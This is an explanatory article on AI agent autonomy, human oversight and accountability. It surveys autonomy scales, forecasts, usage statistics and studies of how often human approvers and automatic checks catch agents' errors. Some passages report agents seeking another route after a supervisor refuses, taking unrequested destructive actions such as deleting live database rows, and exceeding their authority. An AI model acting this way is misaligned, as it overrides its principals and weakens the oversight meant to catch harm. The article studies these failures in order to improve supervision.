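# Will AI agents be assistants or autonomous actors, and who answers for their errors?

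## What separates an assistant from an autonomous agent, and what is being forecast

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. A person can throw away a bad letter drafted by a chatbot, but once an agent has sent one, somebody has to deal with the result. Some researchers define the term more strictly than others. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, count any compound software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions within an environment. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, also require that the software can make plans to fit its context, in an environment it cannot fully predict.

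Many people expect AI agents to work mainly as assistants, meaning that a person sets their goals and reviews their important actions or results. They usually argue that unsupervised errors are damaging and that someone must answer for them. Others expect agents to be autonomous actors, which choose and carry out consequential actions that no person reviews before they take effect. They argue that agents will keep getting more capable while human attention stays scarce, so people will review less of their work.

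### One invoice, three arrangements

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice for €4,200 arrives by email. The agent opens it, matches it to a purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank details, enters the payment and sends the money. The company is the deployer because it puts the agent to work for its own purposes. Here it is also the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. The developer is the firm that built the agent or the model underneath it.

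The company might require a clerk to approve each payment before it goes out, an arrangement called a human in the loop. If a fraudster sent the invoice with false bank details, the clerk's approval is the last chance for a person to notice before the company loses money.

The company could instead let payments go out as the agent makes them, with the clerk as a "human on the loop" who watches a running list and can press stop. The agent does not wait for her, so whether she prevents the bad payment depends on how fast the bank sends the money and whether she is watching. The agent is still an assistant if she reads the list before the bank releases the day's batch, but if the money has already left, she is supervising an autonomous actor.

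In the last arrangement, nobody looks at a payment before it takes effect, and the first review comes when the accounts close at the end of the month. An automatic check, which is software that allows or blocks an action in place of a person, may still stop a transfer to an unfamiliar account.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that both kinds of loop, which come from older systems with clear decision points, fit agents badly. Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving every reply would use up the time she hoped to save, but if she reviewed only overall patterns, she would learn of some harms too late. They propose that she write down rules, values and conditions for escalation beforehand, then inspect the logs and revise the rules. For the invoice, such a rule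 might tell the agent to pay known suppliers up to a limit and to stop whenever bank details change. Their argument is philosophical and leaves open how well people would write such rules. Under this arrangement, a person would have a good deal of control over the agent's purpose but look at very few of its actions.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers graded automation by level long before language models existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea machines, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulators and industry came to rely on. For agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the user's role. The right-hand column below applies these roles to the invoice.

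| User's role | Who does what | The invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The clerk pays the bill and has the agent read out the bank details |
| Collaborator | Both plan and act; the user can take over at any time | The agent matches the order while the clerk queries the price |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent plans the payment run and asks which suppliers come first |
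| Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, lacks credentials or reaches an action that needs sign-off | The agent pays ordinary bills and stops at those above a limit |
| Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user has logs and an emergency off-switch | The agent pays everything and the clerk reads the log |

An agent at the approver level can be an assistant or an autonomous actor, depending on the limit above which payments need the clerk's approval. She approves every payment if the limit is zero but almost none if it is a million euros, which puts the agent close to the observer level, however it is marketed. Feng and colleagues list two further difficulties with approvers: bored users may approve actions without checking them, and an agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

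Mitchell and colleagues instead grade agents by how much of the program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model picks between paths, chooses which tools to call and with what inputs, and controls whether the program continues to another step. At the highest level, it writes and executes new code. An agent can rank very differently on the two scales. A coding agent that writes a script and waits for permission to run it ranks high on the Mitchell scale but in the middle of the Feng scale. An invoice agent that has a single payment function and runs unattended all month ranks in the middle of the Mitchell scale but high on the Feng scale.

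So claims about "fully autonomous" agents need careful reading. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but one of the scales it compares reserves that label for systems that perform all tasks without oversight or control. An agent that pays small bills without anyone checking falls far short of that standard, but it is still an autonomous actor for those bills.

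### Autonomy as a choice

The same agent, with the same model and permissions, could work under any of the three invoice arrangements. This is the main argument of Feng and colleagues. They define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend a system to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator, but does so all day in the background, has high autonomy and low agency.

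Capability still matters, because it determines how little supervision a deployer can provide at a given error rate. Feng and colleagues propose a test of autonomy that shows this. An evaluator sets a success threshold, runs the agent alone, and then adds human involvement round by round (approvals first, then advice, then closer collaboration) until the agent reaches the threshold. The least involvement that suffices gives the autonomy level. The test fits a little awkwardly with the rest of their essay, because it measures how much help an agent needs, which is largely capability, while their definition of autonomy concerns how much involvement its designers built in. But a forecaster needs roughly these two quantities, since capability limits how much autonomy is useful, and developers and deployers decide how much of it to allow.

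### Three predictions in one

The prediction that people will stay in charge of AI agents contains at least three claims, and each could fail while the others held.

One part of the forecast is that people will set the goals. For example, someone at a company decides that it should pay its suppliers, and on what terms. Evidence against this claim would be agents that routinely start consequential projects of their own, such as taking on new suppliers or opening new lines of research, under a mandate too broad for anyone to predict where it would lead.

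Another claim is that people will review the agents' actions. It would count against this claim if a large and growing share of consequential actions took effect before anyone had looked at them. It would also count against it if people approved actions faster than they could read them, so a tidy record of approvals is not enough to confirm the claim. The most direct evidence is data on how people use agents.

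The last forecast is that people will answer for the results. Evidence against it would be a run of harmful errors after which no person or company explains, repairs or pays, or a legal rule that leaves the loss with the victim because the agent acted independently. A rise in unsupervised agents would not be evidence against it. In the month-end arrangement, the company set the goal and nobody reviewed the payment, but the company still has to pay its real supplier. Conversely, a clerk could approve every payment while the contracts leave an injured outsider with nobody to claim from.

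The common argument for assistants is that someone must answer for errors, so someone must check the work. This follows only if checking each action is the cheapest way, or the only tolerable way, for the answerable party to limit its losses. Much of the disagreement about agents is over whether that is true.

Answering for an error can mean being accountable, morally responsible or legally liable. If the agent sends €4,200 to a fraudster, the company is accountable, meaning it has a duty to explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences. Moral responsibility concerns whether anyone deserves blame, which usually depends on what the person controlled and could foresee. The clerk who approved the payment, her two-hundredth of the day, may deserve a little blame or none. When no person seems fairly to blame, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap. Liability is a legal obligation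 to pay for harm or accept a penalty, and the law can impose it on a blameless party or fail to impose it on a blameworthy one. Baum and colleagues add a position between blame and liability. They hold that a principal has a duty to set good rules for the agent beforehand, and afterwards owes an answer for what it did even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

### Who expects what

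Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They compare this with industrialisation, when factory workers moved from manual work to monitoring assembly lines and dealing with breakdowns. They think people will also spend more of their work specifying tasks, since saying exactly what one wants is a surprisingly large part of any outsourced project. They expect market forces to drive most of this shift, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to make business sense, and they want regulation to help.

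Narayanan and Kapoor expect more from audits, monitoring, restricted permissions, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that halt a system once it crosses a threshold than from human approval of every action, which they regard as an extreme form of oversight. In most settings, they argue, requiring such approval destroys so much of the benefit of automation that the approver becomes a rubber stamp or the company loses to a less safe competitor. Their essay therefore supports the claim about goals and gives developers and deployers the main responsibility for accidents, but it offers only weak support for review of individual actions, so it does not quite forecast assistants. It also leaves two conflicting market pressures unresolved, since a company can lose to competitors because its agents make expensive mistakes or because its clerks slow everything down. Which pressure is stronger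 depends on whether the deployer bears the cost of its agents' mistakes, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies able to push such costs onto others have often competed by lowering safety standards. They also assume that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI's help.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In its scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional company's AIs become more capable and harder to supervise with each generation, until a shrinking and increasingly sidelined group of people manages a corporation of AIs. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was roughly 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. By November its forecasters had shortened their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive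 in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' biggest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR put Anthropic's current progress at about twice its historical rate, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The group derives from this a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In their most aggressive earlier forecast, they gave a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4 percent chance, and they have not settled on why their model did not predict it. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

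These are forecasts of capability. Lifland and colleagues define the superhuman researcher roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A company could pass that point and still keep all its staff and have them approve every experiment. Predicting autonomous actors requires the further assumption that people will be unable or unwilling to keep checking, as happens in the scenario.

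OpenAI has changed how it describes the AI researcher it plans to build. In October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the company aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher, able to run independent projects, by March 2028. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026) kept the March 2028 date but said the system would remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people" and would work alongside the company's own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its intern goal with a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The goal was now an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision".

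The change of wording may not mean much, since "fully autonomous" was a reporter's paraphrase and companies have reason to describe their plans reassuringly. The list of what people at OpenAI still do is more informative. They choose what the research should aim at, pick which ideas and findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. The list covers goals and large decisions but does not include checking an agent's individual steps. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finish 46 percent of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models.

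Outside forecasters give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records.

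Differences in definition explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute required a commercial product, a cost limit and the agreement of a majority, all of which push the date back, and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. But their white-collar milestone is harder to meet, because AI must beat top experts at virtually all tasks. The panel also answered months before METR's estimate appeared, and near-term progress was already running ahead of its forecasts. Experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic had already reached three hours and six minutes. This is a reason to treat 2050 as a late estimate, though a software benchmark is weak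 evidence about other occupations.

### What people recommend

Some of the best-known texts on agents argue about what people should build, which is poor evidence of what they will build. Even a single document can recommend one thing and predict another. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman researcher in 2027 but urge the industry to pause before it gets there. Their forecast assumes that companies won't take this advice, so a pause wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

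Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and execute their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They reviewed research, product marketing and case studies, grouped the benefits and risks under values such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and concluded that risks to people grow as users cede control. They found no clear benefit to full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control. Their study is a structured judgement and contains no measured rates of harm. One of its examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example shows that human checking can matter greatly, but it does not show how often people catch errors in ordinary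 work.

In *Two Models for Agentic AI*, a column the Gulf Times carried in full, the economist Acemoglu (2025) favours much less autonomy than Mitchell and colleagues would permit. He wants AI to be an adviser that gives people tailored recommendations and leaves every decision to them. The ban that Mitchell and colleagues want would not cover an invoice agent that ran unattended but could call only one payment function, whereas Acemoglu's adviser would leave the payment to a person. Two of his reasons are that people learn and find purpose by making decisions, and that autonomous agents would replace more workers. He also argues that most human buyers lack the nerve to insist on the lowest possible price every time, but a company could train an agent to do so. Once both sides had such agents, negotiations would turn into games of chicken in which neither side backs down. Better accuracy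 would not answer this objection, because it does not depend on agents making mistakes.

Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of their highest level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two exceptions. In the first, the agent works in a sealed environment, such as a simulation, where its errors cannot affect the outside world. In the second, the material is too complex for the user to follow, so a user who steps in may add errors that the agent would have avoided alone.

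## How much autonomy people give agents today

To estimate how much autonomy people give agents, researchers have counted individual agent actions, followed whole work sessions, and asked companies about their policies. The results differ widely, partly because the methods measure different things.

### Actions, sessions and policies

The invoice agent takes five steps to pay a bill, from opening the email to sending the money. If the clerk approves only the last step, a person has approved 20 percent of the agent's actions but has taken part in every session. The company's finance director could truthfully say in a survey both that agents start payments and that people approve them.

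If the clerk has to approve only bills above €1,000, and one bill in ten is that large, she approves 2 percent of the agent's actions and takes part in 10 percent of its sessions. The director could still give the same answers.

Counting actions also gives the most weight to long jobs, because a coding task with 300 file edits counts 60 times as much as a bill payment that takes five actions. Session records show how a person and an agent divide the work, but they usually cover only one company's product. Researchers can use surveys to ask about signing contracts or moving money, which are rare in AI companies' records, but managers do not always know what their staff let agents do.

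### Anthropic's count of actions

The largest published count is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. The researchers could not read the data for privacy reasons, so they had Claude label each call from its context.

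By these labels, 73 percent of the calls had a human involved in some way, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring approval. In 0.8 percent of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, the action appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The headline figures do not include how many of these a person had approved.

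The 73 percent is probably too high as a measure of supervision. Anthropic checked the labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A transcript can include the words of someone who isn't directing the agent, such as a user whose message the agent is moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But it can also miss human oversight, because customers may review an agent's work in their own software, where Anthropic cannot see it.

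People were less involved in harder tasks. Claude detected human involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 percent of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

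To test the point about experience, Anthropic looked at whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted more often. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted on 5 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), and more experienced users on about 9 percent.

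Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they stop approving each action and instead step in when something needs redirecting. This is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of vigilance. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because users already had what they needed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who disliked the tool presumably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

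Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. In 35 percent of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval for an action. Such stops work as a check only if the agent recognises when it should ask, as with Feng and colleagues' approvers.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

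All of this describes one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, which probably helps explain why so few looked irreversible, since a programmer can usually undo an edit. Some of the more autonomous uses were in finance, including cryptocurrency trading, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

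### From approval to automatic checks

By the summer of 2026, many Claude Code users had stopped approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for June. Among active command-line users, 49.5 percent had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

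When prompts did appear, users approved 97 percent of them. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that rate does not prove carelessness. But users of the same product rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. They evidently push back more often on what the agent should do next than on whether it may run a particular command.

On 14 August Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Large organisations still had to opt in at that point, though Anthropic planned to switch them as well. The check examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When a call is blocked, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. In late October Anthropic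 began extending the default to most Claude apps on the individual and team plans.

Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment in which the automatic check caught many more dangerous commands than human testers did. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers rely on).

OpenAI had released a similar option in April for Codex, its agent for coding and other office work. Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs permission to act outside it. In the new mode, a second agent assesses these requests based on what the user wants, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. OpenAI argues that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to wait for a person's approval. The news site Claw Times reports that the new mode cut interruptions about 200-fold, and that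 OpenAI's own developers, tired of prompts, had been loosening their settings or approving actions they did not understand.

Both companies earn more when people use their agents more, so they have a commercial reason to remove approval prompts. The bypass figures suggest that they were also responding to what users were already doing. But defaults strongly affect how people use agents, which complicates any later measurement. A user who never changed the settings counted in February as someone who approved every action and now counts as someone who approves almost none, without having made any decision about autonomy.

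### Who sets the goals

Even if approvals are disappearing, people might still be deciding what agents work on. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tests this with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) and 20 percent of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

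Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average. It took about 16 in sessions where it made most of the planning decisions, and about 8 where the user kept control of execution. It also took more actions per prompt for people who knew the subject well than for novices, about 12 compared with 5, and the more knowledgeable users' sessions succeeded more often. So at least some of the people who delegate most are also those best able to judge the result.

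This is the best evidence that people still set the goals, but the choice of sessions favours that finding. Anthropic included only sessions in which somebody was typing instructions and left out automated runs, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. A person who is typing instructions is bound to make some of the plans. Even in these sessions, Claude made about 30 percent of the planning decisions.

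Autonomy also varies by product. In its June 2026 Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic compared similar requests across products. When people wrote a blog post or article, the median conversation took 13 rounds of exchange in the chat product or Cowork, a less technical agent product, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt. Across all kinds of output, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy on a five-point scale, and about two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the work on the same tasks. The gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that ran on Anthropic's Sonnet models, which suggests that the product affects autonomy more than the model does. However, people who choose Claude Code may already be more inclined to delegate.

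Both users chose the subject of the blog post, but the one in the chat had a dozen more chances to notice a mistake or change direction. The one who gave a single prompt had to catch any problems at the end, and Anthropic's records do not show whether she read the post before publishing it.

People are also giving agents larger tasks. OpenAI and researchers from Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania studied how people use Codex. According to NeuronFeed's account of the study, by May 2026, 70.2 percent of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and a quarter had given it one that would take more than eight hours. Someone who hands over a day's work sets the goal once and leaves many smaller choices to the agent.

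Most users do not yet manage several agents at once. Buteau, summarising the same research, reports that about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI ran only one at a time, while 28.6 percent of OpenAI's staff ran five or more. OpenAI presents its staff as an example of how people might work once cost, access and training no longer limit them, but employees of an AI company are not typical office workers. Some of the study's figures also make agents look more widespread than they are, because agents generate a great deal of text per user. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produced 63 percent of the text that OpenAI's models generated for outside organisations, yet only about 17 percent of active users there used it.

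### What companies say they allow

In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports on monthly surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. In July, 75 percent of respondents whose organisations deploy agents said they already let agents make some production changes based on automated tests alone, or were building systems to allow this within a year. In August, that share fell to 56 percent, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

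The fall probably exaggerates any change in opinion. Only 140 people answered in August, about 118 of them at organisations that deploy agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of roughly nine points, and this sample wasn't random. The respondents were volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and different people answered each month. The August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but Plumb notes that the share also fell among them, from 88 to 61 percent. A June survey put the figure at 66 percent, according to Oriserve's *When 66% of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents Without Human Review*. If VentureBeat calculated it the same way, July was unusually high and the overall trend is unclear.

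The 56 percent also includes respondents who did not yet allow unreviewed changes. In August, 32 percent of respondents at organisations with agents already allowed them, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes. The other 24 percent were still building towards it. They had some reason for caution, since 61 percent of respondents whose organisations test agents before release had seen at least one pass the tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed.

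A larger survey covers decisions outside software. EY, which sells advice on risk and controls, and Oxford Economics asked 1,754 senior leaders in business and government what their agents may do. EY (2026) announced the results in December, and the figures here come from EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Agents could make or approve material business decisions at 41 percent of the organisations, start financial transactions at 21 percent, and sign and carry out contracts at 19 percent. Fifty-two percent of the organisations had real-time oversight of most or all of their agents.

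An agent allowed to start a transaction may still need a clerk to release it, so the 21 percent is not a count of unsupervised payments. EY's figures on future plans address approval more directly. Among the 6 percent of organisations that could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, 54 percent were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33 percent of the rest. This is only an association, and the smaller group had about 105 respondents, but it suggests that some companies treat monitoring and recovery as a substitute for approval.

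*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey that found even more autonomy. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. For each of five kinds of AI, between 54 and 59 percent said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. However, the five kinds included predictive analytics and older process automation, so many of these systems are not AI agents in the sense used here.

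Workers describe much closer supervision. For *Agents on a leash* (2026), the programming website Stack Overflow asked 1,100 developers and other professionals in April whether they let agents complete tasks without their intervention.

| Answer | What the respondent does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Reviews all output before the agent changes or opens any file | 36 percent |
| Rarely | Reviews most of the work and stops the agent frequently | 24 percent |
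| Sometimes | Lets agents work alone on simple tasks and often halts complex ones | 19 percent |
| Often | Lets agents work alone on both, watches closely and stops them occasionally | 15 percent |
| Mostly | Lets agents work for long periods without stepping in | 6 percent |

The "never" and "rarely" answers add up to 60 percent, although Stack Overflow's article puts the total at 63. Stack Overflow (2026) recruited respondents through an open invitation on its blog, so they were self-selected. They also reported their own habits and may remember reviewing more than they did. Still, their answers are compatible with Anthropic's bypass figures, because someone who once clicked "don't ask again" counts toward Anthropic's 62 percent but could reasonably tell Stack Overflow that she rarely lets an agent work alone.

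### Whether people review the results

These findings may be compatible if people are giving up approval of each action but still setting goals and reviewing results. For software, there is strong evidence that people are giving up this approval. There is good evidence that they still set goals in interactive sessions, but little evidence either way in automated ones. Much less is known about whether they review results.

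The VentureBeat survey fits this reading better than it first appears to. Finished work reaches customers through changes to production, so a company can let an agent run hundreds of commands without approval and still require a person to approve the release. Two of the customers that Anthropic describes work this way. Adobe's agents build and check pages for its website, Nuro's agents run research overnight, and engineers at both companies receive the finished changes for review.

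Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that somebody can inspect before it joins the main code. In August 2026, 19.4 percent of the public pull requests that the tracking site Amplifying follows carried a coding agent's mark, and the true share is higher because some agents work under the developer's own name. A pull request does not guarantee careful review, since a person may approve it at a glance or leave the decision to another agent.

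The amount to review is growing quickly. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, conducted by the software company JetBrains between May and July. On average, they estimated that agents had written about 47 percent of their code in the previous month without their help, and 22 percent put the share above 80 percent. These estimates don't show how much of the code anyone reviewed. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45 percent of managers believed that their people used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable. This is a belief about other people's behaviour, but it suggests that supervision may be unreliable when it depends on people reading the final product.

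Results are also harder to review outside programming. Anthropic points out that a programmer can run code to see whether it works, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Some actions, such as sending a payment or signing a contract, leave nothing to inspect before they take effect, so a company that gives up prior approval can only find mistakes afterwards and try to reverse them.

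## How many errors a supervising person catches

To stop an agent's error, a supervisor (the person who approves, watches or reviews its work) must see the action, understand what it will do, recognise that it is wrong, have the time and authority to stop it, and then stop it. If a clerk who approves supplier payments manages each of these five steps nine times in ten, she will stop only about 59 percent of the bad payments (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

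### From seeing an action to stopping it

Some supervisors never see an agent's actions before they happen because they have switched off the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, since they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports show how review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because people write them when something has gone wrong.

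Other supervisors see the action but can't tell what it will do. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. A similar prompt for a payment would give the supplier's name and the amount but omit that the bank details changed yesterday.

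Sometimes even a full description of an action isn't enough for the user to spot an error. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, and some steps later it asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has to connect the request with the earlier copying to see the problem.

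A supervisor who understands an action may still fail to recognise that it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and expertise does not reliably prevent it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the aid. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers who have trouble reviewing an agent's code treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct, although tests can miss errors in anything they don't cover.

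Time pressure weakens all of these steps. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review to meet a deadline, so a long run of approvals may reflect tiredness more than trust. Baum and colleagues consider monitoring the hardest part of a supervisor's job to keep up, because attention drifts and odd events start to look normal. Supervisors can also have less authority in practice than they have formally. A clerk who is free to hold any payment will hold fewer if her manager complains about each late one.

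*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents usually look for another route after a supervisor refuses an action. The supervisor may therefore have to recognise the same mistake again in a different form.

### A test with planted commands

Anthropic tested all of these steps together before it made an automatic check the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

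The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89 percent). The testers stopped about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habit probably explains much of the decline, though people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

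By Anthropic's figures, the testers stopped only 6 commands that the check missed. If either a person or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. But if the person made the final decision and ignored the check, the total would fall back to 143. In practice, a warning from the check would probably make the person more careful. Claude Code does sometimes ask the user for a decision after a block, but the experiment did not test how well people handle those rarer requests.

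Anthropic sells the product, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Developers with their own database at stake would probably read more carefully. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so they should have been easier to recognise than most real mistakes. If most people would approve such a command, it seems harsh to blame the person who approved it.

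The comparison also leaves out false alarms. Software that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent, and Anthropic does not say what share of harmless commands its check blocked in the experiment. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses the check, about 10 percent of sessions include a block. That suggests the check does not interrupt work constantly, but some of those blocks may have been mistaken.

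Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent included an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have differed in other ways, but it points in the same direction.

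Automatic checks are still not reliable in general. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases where agents exceeded their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

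### Mistakes in finished work

A person who has read a dangerous command can stop it with one click, but finished work takes longer to judge. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge it. Thirty-six participants, mostly programmers of intermediate skill, each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automated tests fail in two others, and had a defect that the tests did not detect in the remaining two. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

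Participants readily noticed the faulty code when a test failed, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. So a company could not find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were.

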